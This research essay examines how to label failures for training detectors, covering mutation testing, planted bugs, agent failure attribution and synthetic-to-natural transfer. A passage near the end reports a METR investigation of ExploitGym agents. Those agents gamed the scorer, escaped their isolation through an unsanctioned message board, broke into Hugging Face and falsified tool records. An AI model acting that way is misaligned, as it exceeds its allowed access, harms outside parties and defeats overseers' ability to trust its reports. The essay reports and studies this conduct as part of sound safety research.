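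These manuscripts are a good source of natural failures because their errors, such as the sign error, were not made on request. But someone has to find each error first. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, ran into this problem. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of its team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had taught them how difficult it can be to check the results. He said the models made mistakes that no human who understood the terminology would make, so a referee's sense of where errors usually occur may be less useful.

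### Failures with no checker

If a checker doesn't respond to a failure, it flags failing and sound outputs equally often, so *t* equals *f* and the formula reduces to *p*. The flagged outputs then contain, on average, the same share of failures as a random sample. A failure that makes an output look better than usual would push *t* below *f*. If a checker flagged 1 percent of such failures and 5 percent of sound outputs, with *p* still at 1 percent, only about 0.2 percent of its flags would be right.

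If developers train a model to pass a checker and then use the same checker to collect the model's failures, the failures that remain will tend to be ones the checker misses, even if the checker used to work. The checker flags fewer outputs, which looks like progress, but its labels no longer show which of the remaining outputs are bad.

Some failures can be labelled later, as when an accounting error is discovered at the end of the year. Deception may never be labelled this way, because showing that a statement was false doesn't reveal the intention behind it. A sample of a million conversations might well include some deceptive ones, but nobody can label them if nobody can recognise them.

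## Can simple planted flaws stand in for complex ones?

A constructor who can neither produce a complex failure directly nor recognise one in a sample might still assemble one from simple flaws. A more ambitious version of this reply is that the constructor only needs to plant simple flaws, provided that whatever catches them also catches complex failures.

Software testers have relied on the more ambitious version since the 1970s, and researchers have compared it with more than a thousand real bugs.

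### Two faults that cancel out

*Mutation testing* checks whether a program's tests would detect a bug. A tool makes many slightly altered copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If all the tests pass on a mutant, either the change made no difference or the tests are too weak to detect it.

Real bugs are often more complicated than mutants. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward, who proposed mutation testing in 1978, thought this need not matter because of the *coupling effect*. This is the hypothesis that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program can also detect most of the complex ones.

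Tests that catch simple planted flaws can't detect all complex ones, because faults sometimes cancel out. Suppose a museum charges 2 pounds per person and every school group brings three teachers. A program calculates the price by adding 3 to the number of pupils and doubling the result. One fault multiplies by 3 instead of adding it, and another adds 2 instead of doubling. A test with four pupils catches either fault alone, because the program returns 24 or 9 pounds instead of 14, but it misses the two together because they produce the correct price.

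| Version | Price for 4 pupils | Price for 5 pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: (pupils + 3) × 2 | 14 | 16 |
| First step wrong: (pupils × 3) × 2 | 24 | 30 |
| Second step wrong: (pupils + 3) + 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Both steps wrong: (pupils × 3) + 2 | 14 | 17 |

A test with four pupils catches either fault alone, but the program with both faults passes. This happens only with four pupils, so a second test with any other number would catch the two faults together.

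### Why cancelling should be rare

In 1992, Jeff Offutt reported experiments on small programs in which tests that caught every mutant with one change also caught nearly all the mutants with two. K. S. How Tai Wah later gave a mathematical explanation. He modelled a program as a chain of steps, each of which turns one of *n* possible values into another, and a fault as the replacement of one step with a different function chosen at random.

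The core of the argument is short. Suppose an early faulty step produces a wrong value, as the museum program did when it produced 12 instead of 7. For the test to miss the problem, a later faulty step has to turn that wrong value into exactly the right answer. If all *n* results are equally likely, the chance of this is about 1/*n*. If *k* tests bring different wrong values to the later step, all of them miss the problem with a probability of about

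(1/*n*)^*k*.

With 1,000 possible values and two tests, that is one in a million.

Real programs don't fit this model well. Many steps return only "yes" or "no", and with *n* = 2 a wrong value comes out right half the time. Programmers' mistakes also aren't random functions, since faulty code usually resembles the correct code. Rahul Gopinath and colleagues addressed both objections in *The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017), which covers steps with different sets of inputs and outputs and faults that are small changes to a program's text. They found that the coupling effect still holds when faults interact weakly. When faults interact strongly, the combination can behave quite differently from either fault, and they argue that it should count as a new simple fault.

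This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful to a constructor. The theory covers only combinations whose behaviour follows from their parts. If a combination does something new, someone has to think of it and add it to the list of simple faults.

The coupling effect also gives no assurance about changes that do harm only together. Suppose a program checks twice that a user is allowed to open a file. Deleting both checks lets anyone open it, but deleting only one changes nothing, so no test can catch a single deletion. The programmer may therefore never write a test with a forbidden user, which is needed to catch the double deletion.

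### How well mutants track real faults

We learn little about the bugs that programmers make by combining mutants with other mutants. Andrews and colleagues found mutants about as hard to detect as the real faults in Space, the European Space Agency's program. But Namin and Kakarla repeated the study on the same 38 faults with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

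Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled if this test also caught at least one mutant that the other tests had missed.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, ran a similar study at Google, where a tool shows developers the mutants that their tests miss during code review. Their data covered almost 15 million mutants over six years. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote, and the better the existing tests became at catching new mutants. Projects chose whether to use the tool, so differences between the teams that signed up and those that didn't may explain some of this.

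Those 15 million mutants are evidence about how developers respond to planted faults. To find out whether planted faults correspond to real ones, Petrović and colleagues separately studied 1,502 high-priority bugs, using almost 400,000 mutants. They looked for mutants that the tests missed before the bug was fixed but that the tests accompanying the fix caught. The table compares the two studies. A "rule" is a type of change the mutation tool can make, such as deleting a statement.

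| | Just and colleagues | Petrović and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real faults studied | 357 | 1,502 |
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 (73%) | 1,043 (69%) |
| Uncoupled faults that the researchers inspected | 95 | 50 |
| Needed a stronger version of an existing rule | 25 | 14 |
| Needed a new rule | 7 | 13 |
| No obvious rule would work | 63 | 23 |

The agreement is impressive, given that one study used open-source Java and the other used a company's code in four languages. But coupling here means only that a programmer who tried to catch every mutant would have had a reason to write another test near the fault. That test might catch the mutant and still miss the fault. Coupling can also rest on very few mutants. When the test that exposed the fault ran only code that the other tests already ran, it caught an average of just two mutants that they had missed.

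Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard. They took 144 faults from the same five Java programs and made 32,002 mutants by changing only the lines that developers had changed to fix each fault. They counted a mutant as strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons. Only 9.9 percent of the mutants met this standard, though 51 percent of the faults had at least one mutant that did.

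The low figure for mutants matters to anyone who plants flaws at random. Gay and Salahirad knew where each real fault was and put their mutants in the same place, yet nine out of ten behaved differently from it. About a fifth didn't compile. A crude change to a complicated program can also fail checks that a real bug passed. In Closure, a program that translates and optimises JavaScript, only 57 of 6,061 mutants were strongly coupled, partly because the program's checks on its own intermediate results caught many of them.

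A constructor could keep the one mutant in ten that behaves like a real fault, but would first need the real fault to compare it with. Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping the rules that worked well on past faults. In their data, this would have removed 81 percent of the mutants while leaving many strongly coupled ones. This is a sensible way to find more bugs of the kinds programmers already make.

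### What the mutants missed

Of the 63 faults for which Just and colleagues could find no suitable rule, 37 were wrong or oversimplified algorithms that the developers had to rewrite or modify. Seven consisted of code that shouldn't have been there. In five, the programmer had called the wrong one of two related functions, such as one that returns a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage. The other 14 depended on surrounding code, the limits of computer arithmetic, the assumptions of a software library, or one particular value.

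One of the arithmetic faults shows why small changes can't easily imitate such mistakes. A program had to check whether either of two numbers was zero, and it did this by testing whether their product was zero. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits and discard anything that doesn't fit, so 65,536 × 65,536 also comes out as 0. A constructor has to know about the discarded digits to plant this fault.

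Petrović and colleagues found similar gaps. Some of the bugs that no rule could imitate were subtle but valid configuration changes, and others were errors in a specification or communication protocol. They conclude that mutation testing can help show whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

About 18 percent of the faults in the Java programs had no suitable rule. If the 50 bugs that Petrović and colleagues inspected are typical of the uncoupled ones, the figure at Google is about 14 percent. So composition by mutation misses about one known bug in six. The share among unknown bugs could be much higher, because somebody had noticed, understood and fixed every bug in these studies.

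Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and found that the sets that caught more mutants usually caught more real faults. For the uncoupled faults, however, the correlation was negligible or even negative.

### Trying to rebuild real bugs

The coupling studies don't show whether a constructor could build the real bugs by combining mutations. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tried to do this for 397 bugs from five Java projects. Some bugs affected several files, so the researchers had 471 changed files to reproduce. For each file, a program searched for a sequence of mutations that would turn the corrected version back into the faulty one.

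With the 11 standard rules of a popular mutation tool, the search completely reproduced 14 of the 471 files, each with a single mutation. Stein and colleagues then added five more flexible rules, such as replacing any name with another valid name, which raised the total to 27. Some of these files took up to four mutations.

Most of the failures had little to do with how complicated the bugs were. The faulty files often contained a function call or a conditional block that the corrected files lacked, and the rules could change or delete code but couldn't add these. In principle, a tool could insert every possible call at every possible place, but Stein and colleagues put the chance of randomly choosing a useful one at practically zero. They estimate that with the right rules, 60 percent of the bugs could be reproduced in ten changes or fewer, though this assumes that their partial reproductions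 were about half finished.

Repeated mutation rarely reproduces real bugs, even though tests that expose real bugs often catch mutants too. These results are compatible because a test compares the program's output with the expected output, regardless of what the mistake looks like in the code.

A detector trained on mutants may not benefit from coupling as tests do. It could if it worked out what the code does, but it could also learn what mutants look like, such as the gap left by a deleted statement, and the reproduction study suggests that this would be a poor guide to real bugs. None of these four studies trained a detector, so their results support composition only for detectors that check behaviour.

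A test also includes the right answer, so whoever wrote the museum test had to know that a group with four pupils pays 14 pounds. Nobody can supply the right answer for errors that no human would recognise.

### Bugs made from failed repairs

Language models can add calls and conditions that make sense in context, which removes one of the obstacles Stein and colleagues faced. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. The model first breaks working code, then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. When repairing the bug, it receives the original tests as a description of what the program should do.

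If the repair fails, the partly repaired program becomes a new, *higher-order* bug. It combines the original damage with whatever mistakes the model made while trying to fix it. Nobody needs to understand how these interact, because the tests still fail. Nobody planted the model's mistakes on purpose, so they are much like the accidental bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected from agents adding features. Wei and colleagues stop at a second attempt because later rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

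They also check that every part of a bug matters. When the first bug spans several files, a script restores one file at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again. This procedure would accept the program with both permission checks deleted, even if they were in different files, because restoring either one would keep forbidden users out. But it would do so only if one of the tests tried to open a file as a forbidden user.

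Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Both gains were larger than those from training the same model on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The model was learning to repair bugs rather than detect them. Wei and colleagues varied how the model planted the first bug and how they rewarded the model, so their comparisons don't show how much the higher-order bugs contributed.

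When simply asked to introduce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes close to ordinary mutants, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Training on these gave the worst results of the three methods compared. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing such removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project, so some of the mixture's variety came from the project's history.

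Wei and colleagues describe a way that composition could go wrong. The model earns the most for planting bugs that it can repair occasionally, and they calculate that the best target is a success rate of about 20 percent. It could reach this by chaining together bugs of medium difficulty. If the model fixes a certain kind of bug 80 percent of the time, and its successes are independent, it will fix a chain of seven such bugs

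0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

of the time. Every example would then be as hard as the reward asks for, but the model would see only one kind of bug. Wei and colleagues offer this as a theoretical risk. Their remedies are to draw on many real projects and to stop the bug-planting model from straying far from its original instructions.

### Faults between modules

Some complex faults span several pieces of code. *SWE-Hub* (2026), by Baidu's Qianfan team, observes that much synthetic bug data changes only a single function or file, so it has too few failures that depend on how parts of a program work together. Its Bug Agent plants faults across modules, the separate parts of a large program, so that the symptoms can appear far from the cause. The agent then writes a user-style report that describes the symptoms and how to reproduce them without revealing the cause.

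Suppose one module starts recording sales in local time while another still reads them as UTC. Each module works as its programmers intended and may pass its own tests, but some customers receive invoices with the wrong date. A reviewer who reads one file at a time might find nothing wrong. A constructor who knows how both modules handle time can plant the fault with a small change, then confirm it by checking the date on an invoice.

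This is close to the best case for composition. The fault is hard to find because its cause and symptom are in different places, but every part of it is familiar to software engineers. They know that modules can handle time inconsistently, and they know what date should be on the invoice.

The number of such combinations grows quickly. The vault operator who knows of 100 weaknesses can choose 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Many of these would do nothing useful, but the operator could try them and keep the ones that fool an observer. A detector trained on those might learn to catch attacks much more complex than any single weakness allows. But none of the combinations would include the transistor attack, because that weakness isn't among the 100.

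## Can harm that unfolds over many steps be labelled by construction?

A fault that spans two modules still has a symptom that someone can check, such as a wrong date on an invoice. An AI *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment system, can also do harm through a long series of actions that are each acceptable on their own. The label "harmful" then applies to the whole run, and a constructor can assign it only by knowing what the run would cause.

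### Twenty transfers

Suppose an agent manages the accounts of a charity that keeps 100,000 pounds in reserve for emergencies. The agent can move up to 5,000 pounds without approval. Over a year it makes 20 transfers of 4,800 pounds from the reserve to budgets for heating, overtime and software, and gives a sensible reason each time. In December the roof collapses, and the repair costs 60,000 pounds when only 4,000 is left in the reserve.

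A constructor could write this run in an afternoon, but would be surer of some parts than others.

| Claim | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| The agent made 20 transfers of 4,800 pounds | The record of the run |
| The plan was to empty the reserve | The constructor's own instructions |
| The reserve fell to 4,000 pounds | Arithmetic, if nobody pays in or stops the transfers |
| The charity can't pay for an emergency | A prediction about what will go wrong and what it will cost |

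The constructor knows the plan but can only predict whether it will cause damage. Suppose the plan is to drain a roof repair reserve through a series of transfers. A treasurer might step in after six transfers, a donor might refill the reserve in June, or the roof might hold without repairs.

The same 20 transfers would be harmless if the charity's trustees had voted to spend the reserve, so a constructor could make a known-good example by keeping the transfers and adding the minutes of that vote. The labels "authorised" and "unauthorised" are safer than "harmless" and "harmful", because the constructor decides whether the vote took place.

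Labelling each transfer "harmful" would teach a detector to flag ordinary payments, and false alarms add up over a long run. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

of sound 20-step runs, and in almost every sound run of 1,000 steps. The coupling effect doesn't help here, because a single transfer of 4,800 pounds isn't a fault that a test could catch.

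### Altering one step and replaying the run

When one step can ruin a run, a constructor can alter that step and observe the result instead of predicting it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgenTracer* with six systems in which several agents share a task, such as writing a program or researching a question online. They took a run that had reached the right answer, had a language model corrupt one step, and let the agents continue from there. If the final answer was then wrong, they labelled the corrupted step as the cause. Otherwise they tried another step.

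They labelled natural failures by reversing the procedure. A language model that had the correct answer went through a failed run from the beginning and proposed a small correction to each step. After each correction, the agents replayed the rest of the run. They labelled the earliest step whose correction led to the right answer.

The cause of a failure can come long before the symptom. In one example, the agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula. An agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake only became apparent at step 11. A small model without special training attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6.

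Agents' replies are partly random, so a replay can fail for reasons unrelated to the altered step. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by starting from successful runs made with settings that remove most of the randomness. A language model then injected errors of 14 types, which other researchers had catalogued from more than 150 real failures.

Kong and colleagues sometimes injected several errors into one run. They kept the run if it failed, and the label listed every injected error. If one error ruined the answer and another made no difference, the label would still list both, because the replay confirms only that the errors together caused the failure. Replaying the run with each error removed in turn would help show which errors contributed, much as Wei and colleagues restored one file at a time to check that every part of a bug mattered.

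People can also check the injected runs by hand. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) did this for every run and discarded those that were invalid or unreasonable. This left 303 runs, compared with 9,533 in the collection by Kong and colleagues.

A constructor can also plant the cause of a mistake and see whether the agent makes it. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters what a tool sends back but leaves the agent's actions alone. It tested five agent setups on 12 types of fault, ten times per type. On average, the setups passed about nine tests in ten when the fault was in running the tool, but fewer than five in ten when it was in the quality of the data. This is probably because a failed tool often produces an error message, while a plausible wrong figure comes with no warning.

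Replaying with one step changed would find no cause for the charity's loss. Without one of the transfers, the reserve would hold 8,800 pounds, still far short of the 60,000 needed for the roof. Someone would have to cancel 12 of the 20 transfers before the charity could pay for it. Counting the transfers is enough here because they are identical, but 20 different actions would have 2²⁰ combinations, and testing them all would take more than a million replays.

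### Scores on injected and natural failures

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,476 labelled runs and used about nine-tenths of them to train a model with 8 billion parameters to name the step that caused a failure. They tested it on the rest without showing it the correct answers to the tasks. Training raised the share of runs in which it named the right step from 1 to 19 percent for programming, from 13 to 58 percent for mathematics and from 15 to 36 percent for general runs. The test runs mixed injected and natural failures, and they don't give separate scores for the two.

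They also tested the model on Who&When, a benchmark of natural failures in which people marked the responsible agent and step. The model identified the right step in 20.7 percent of runs by hand-designed systems and 37.3 percent of runs by automatically generated ones, up from 3.5 and 5.6 percent before training. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, scored 19.0 and 38.8 percent. Judging by the percentages, the hand-designed group contains 58 runs, so the trained model beat Sonnet 4 there by a single run. Training clearly helped the small model, but the training data included natural failures labelled by replay, so the improvement can't be attributed to injection alone.

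Kong and colleagues report results for injected and natural failures separately. They set aside 600 injected failures for testing and used the 184 runs in Who&When as natural ones. The table shows micro-F1 scores for their best model, which has 14 billion parameters. Micro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the model had to identify | Injected: before | Injected: after | Natural: before | Natural: after |
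| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent responsible | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Type of error | 20.2 | 27.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Both together | 5.5 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Training improved the model's ability to identify the responsible agent by 41 points on injected failures but by only 1 point on natural ones. The gap was narrower for an 8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 27.8 to 45.5 on natural failures. The natural scores for error type are less reliable because a language model sorted people's written explanations into the 14 types.

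Scores on injected failures kept improving with more training, but scores on natural failures peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. Kong and colleagues think the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic runs.

Natural failures are hard to label partly because it is hard to decide what the right answer is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The benchmark attributes the failure to step 16. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed, and injecting failures avoids much of this disagreement.

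Later methods have improved on these scores. *FALAT* (2026) searches the dependencies between steps and identifies the right step in 29.1 percent of the runs by hand-designed systems, compared with 17.0 percent for an earlier method using the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. That model was well behind the strongest available by 2026, so newer ones might do better.

### Simulating the consequences

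A constructor could label the charity's run by simulating a year of its accounts twice, once with the agent's transfers and once without, and checking whether the charity paid every bill. If a bill goes unpaid only when the agent makes the transfers, the transfers caused the damage in that simulated year. This comparison tests all 20 transfers together, so it works even though no single transfer made the difference.

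One simulated year is weak evidence, because the constructor chose when the roof would collapse. The constructor could instead simulate 1,000 years without the transfers and 1,000 with them, with emergencies occurring at random. If the charity fails to pay a bill in 20 of the years without the transfers and 300 of the years with them, the transfers raise the risk from 2 to 30 percent. The constructor can then label the run "dangerous" even if nothing goes wrong in a particular year.

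But the 30 percent depends on how often the constructor makes roofs collapse. The simulation also leaves out anything the constructor didn't think of, such as a bank that raises the charity's interest rate when the reserve shrinks.

A test of the end state can also accept runs that should fail. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and submit a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking in as intended. METR understands that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these flags, in which case a constructor who relied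 on it would have labelled cheating as success.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a stricter scorer that would read the record of each run. Some looked for information about this scorer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A test that checked only the flag would have missed the break-in, because the damage was outside the simulation.

### Labels from what happened later

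Developers can also wait for real consequences and then label the runs that led to them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, showed that the agents' actions could harm a real company, so nobody had to predict it.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents assigned each other parts of the work. The investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting humans, but none that tried to.

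The records were incomplete, and agents had falsified parts of some of them. At least 96 transcripts contained a false record of what a tool had done. All the falsifications that METR found were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

METR's conclusions about motive are less certain. It found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, produced these counts by sorting the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading.

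Written reasoning may also be an incomplete guide to why a model acted. Here it is probably better evidence than usual, because the agents worked hard to falsify tool records but didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning. In many transcripts, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond the assigned task. These acknowledgements support the label "knew it was out of scope" better than any label about the agents' ultimate goals.

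The investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

Knowing the outcome isn't enough to decide which steps to blame. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about a task that couldn't be done as specified. In hindsight that message looks like the beginning of the attack, but deleting it might have changed little, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Replaying the incident would be difficult, because OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

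A label for a whole run can also hide good decisions within it. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling the plan social engineering, but METR thinks the same agent probably took part in the attack.

The 700 attackers are closer to one known-bad example than to 700 independent ones, because nearly all were copies of one model and they shared a message board over the same few days. They also began their messages with "zz", and OpenAI used those letters in the search that found most of the transcripts. A detector trained to separate these runs from ordinary ones could therefore do very well just by checking for "zz".

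Collecting independent examples would take much longer. If a kind of harm happened in one of every 10,000 deployments that each lasted a year, developers would need about a million such deployments to collect 100 cases, and would have to let the harm happen in all 100.

Developers could instead use one incident to improve their simulations. They could add an outside company to attack and a hidden channel between agents, then generate thousands of runs and check how each one ends. The new runs would still be variations on a known failure.

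## Do detectors trained on planted errors find natural ones?

Variations on a known failure are useful only if a detector trained on them also catches failures that nobody planted. *Synthetic-to-natural transfer* is how well a detector trained on planted flaws finds natural ones. The cleanest test keeps the kind and difficulty of the flaws roughly constant and varies only their source. For example, a detector could be trained on payroll programs in which a constructor changed "on or before" to "before", then tested on programs in which a programmer made the same mistake by accident.

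A detector trained on the right kind of flaw can still fail this test, because planted and natural examples may differ in other ways. Any such difference between the training examples and the ones the detector is later used on is a *distribution shift*. Learning theory gives an upper bound on how much harm a shift can do.

### Three terms that limit the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier trained on examples from one collection, the source, and used on another, the target. Here the source is a constructed set and the target is natural work. Let εₛ(*h*) be the share of source examples that a detector *h* gets wrong, and εₜ(*h*) the share of target examples. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is

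εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

For any two detectors that training could produce, we can compare how often they disagree with each other on the source and on the target. The term ½*d* is the largest difference between those two rates over all such pairs. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every simple case. If they disagree on about 40 percent of the sophisticated ones, ½*d* is at least about 0.4.

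The term λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single detector can achieve. It is large when the same evidence should be labeled differently in the source and the target. Suppose rounding half-pennies up is a bug in every constructed payroll program, but most real companies require it. A detector that sees only the code has to be wrong about either the constructed programs or most of the real ones.

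The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the detector that achieves λ.

1. On the target, *h* is wrong at most as often as *h*\* is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree at most as often as *h* is wrong plus as often as *h*\* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

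Suppose the three terms are 2, 5 and 3 percent, so the detector is wrong about at most 10 percent of natural programs. If only 1 percent of natural programs contain the bug, the detector could miss every one and still be within that limit. A more useful limit would need a target collection in which failures are common, and someone would have to find those natural failures first.

Even εₛ depends partly on natural flaws, although the constructor has all the labels. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark that plants security vulnerabilities in code from GitHub, assumes that the original code had none. It acknowledges that if a model finds a vulnerability that was already there, the finding is counted as a false alarm.

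In principle, ½*d* can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, since the better such a classifier does, the more the two collections differ. They tested this on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether a clothing review was positive after training on reviews of other products. When the source was book or DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of guessing, so the bound gave no useful number. The distance was still a fair guide to which products would transfer badly. But their method underestimates *d*, and a guarantee needs an overestimate. Computing *d* exactly is intractable for the classifiers they used.

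Estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible in their experiment on reviews, and pointed out that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure it wouldn't need the source data. Ignoring λ is reasonable there because "excellent" is praise whether it describes a novel or a coat, but nobody knows in advance whether it is reasonable for planted and natural flaws.

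A detector trained on planted flaws can still fail on natural ones, even when the planted flaws are so realistic that nobody can tell the two apart. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, restated here in terms of flaws. Each example is a number. Source examples lie between −1 and 0 and are flawed above −½, while target examples lie between 1 and 2 and are flawed below 1½. The rule "flawed if between −½ and 1½" classifies both correctly. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both collections fill the range from 0 to 1, so nothing distinguishes them. But the source flaws are now in the upper half of the range and the target flaws in the lower half, so a detector that gets every source example right gets every target example wrong. The adjustment has reduced *d*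 to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1.

The example is contrived, and the damage comes from discarding the information that separated the collections. Still, it shows that realism alone doesn't guarantee good transfer.

### One wrong word in a program

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) provides the most detailed measurements for bug detectors. Its models were tiny by 2026 standards, but it separates causes that later work often mixes together. It covers three simple kinds of bug in Python code: a wrong variable, a wrong operator (such as "<" for "<="), and two arguments in the wrong order. Earlier detectors had scored over 90 percent on test sets of injected bugs, but on real software their *precision*, the share of warnings that were right, was below 10 percent.

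He et al. reproduced the drop in performance in stages. They trained a detector on injected wrong-variable bugs, and it was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. They then replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub. Precision fell by 7 percent and *recall*, the share of bugs found, fell by 56 percent. Finally, they added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as they are in real projects, and precision fell to 3 percent.

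That last drop would happen with bugs of any origin, because false alarms outnumber correct warnings whenever failures are rare. The fall in recall, however, does depend on whether the bugs were planted or real. He and colleagues collected only real bugs that the injection rules could also have produced, so new kinds of mistake don't explain it. The real bugs may still have been somewhat harder to detect, since each had got past the programmer who wrote it.

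They remedied this by training in two phases. To learn to find wrong variables, the detector first trained on 147,409 functions with an injected bug and the same number without. It then trained on 626 real bugs along with 118,888 functions assumed to be correct. The second phase used 872 real bugs for wrong operators and 469 for swapped arguments. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same data, with the reported percentages converted into counts.

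| Training data | Wrong variable: found (of 336) | Wrong variable: false alarms | Wrong operator: found (of 491) | Wrong operator: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Injected and real, mixed | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Injected, then rare injected | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Injected, then rare real | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

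The two-phase detector kept most of the recall for wrong operators and removed over 90 percent of the false alarms. For wrong variables, it became usable but missed 290 of the 336 bugs. Some of this change depends on where the alarm threshold is set. But He and colleagues also compared the detectors across all thresholds, and the two-phase detector had three to four times the average precision of those trained on injected bugs alone or on the mixture.

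The last two rows of the table differ only in the origin of a few hundred bugs. The detector found 29 wrong operators with injected bugs in the second phase and 216 with real ones. But the injected bugs in the first phase were also necessary. A detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs labelled everything as correct, presumably because 626 bugs among more than 100,000 bug-free functions gave it too little to learn from.

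As He and colleagues added real bugs to the second phase, precision improved throughout, but recall fell at first. Recall began to recover only when they used about 16 to 32 percent of the real data, which is very roughly 100 to 200 wrong-variable bugs or 140 to 280 wrong-operator bugs.

They also ran the detectors on the latest versions of projects they hadn't used for training data, and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Half of the wrong-variable warnings were real bugs and another 10 were poor coding. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs, and 80 concerned coding conventions, such as writing "== None" instead of "is None". The detector flagged these because its natural training examples included such changes, labelled as bug fixes. The injected examples didn't have this labelling problem.

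### Natural examples with bad labels

Research on security vulnerabilities also faces that labelling problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers usually label real-world datasets automatically, for example from the code changes that fixed a vulnerability. It describes injected vulnerabilities as precisely labelled but possibly too simple.

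*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) examined seven public collections of vulnerable code. In the largest, BigVul, 94 percent of the pairs had a "vulnerable" version identical to the "fixed" one. A model trained on BigVul scored 77.6 percent on held-out BigVul examples but 51.9 percent on BenchVul, a new benchmark the team checked by hand, where guessing would score 50. Poor labels and quirks of the collection were enough to cause a drop that could be mistaken for a failure of synthetic-to-natural transfer, even though the training examples came from real software.

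The same model did much better after training on TitanVul, a cleaned collection of 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes, scoring 76.7 percent on BenchVul. The team then added artificial examples of rare but dangerous types of vulnerability. One language-model agent described an application and an attack, another wrote code with the weakness, a third repaired it, and a fourth checked both versions. With these examples in the training set, the score rose to 87.4 percent.

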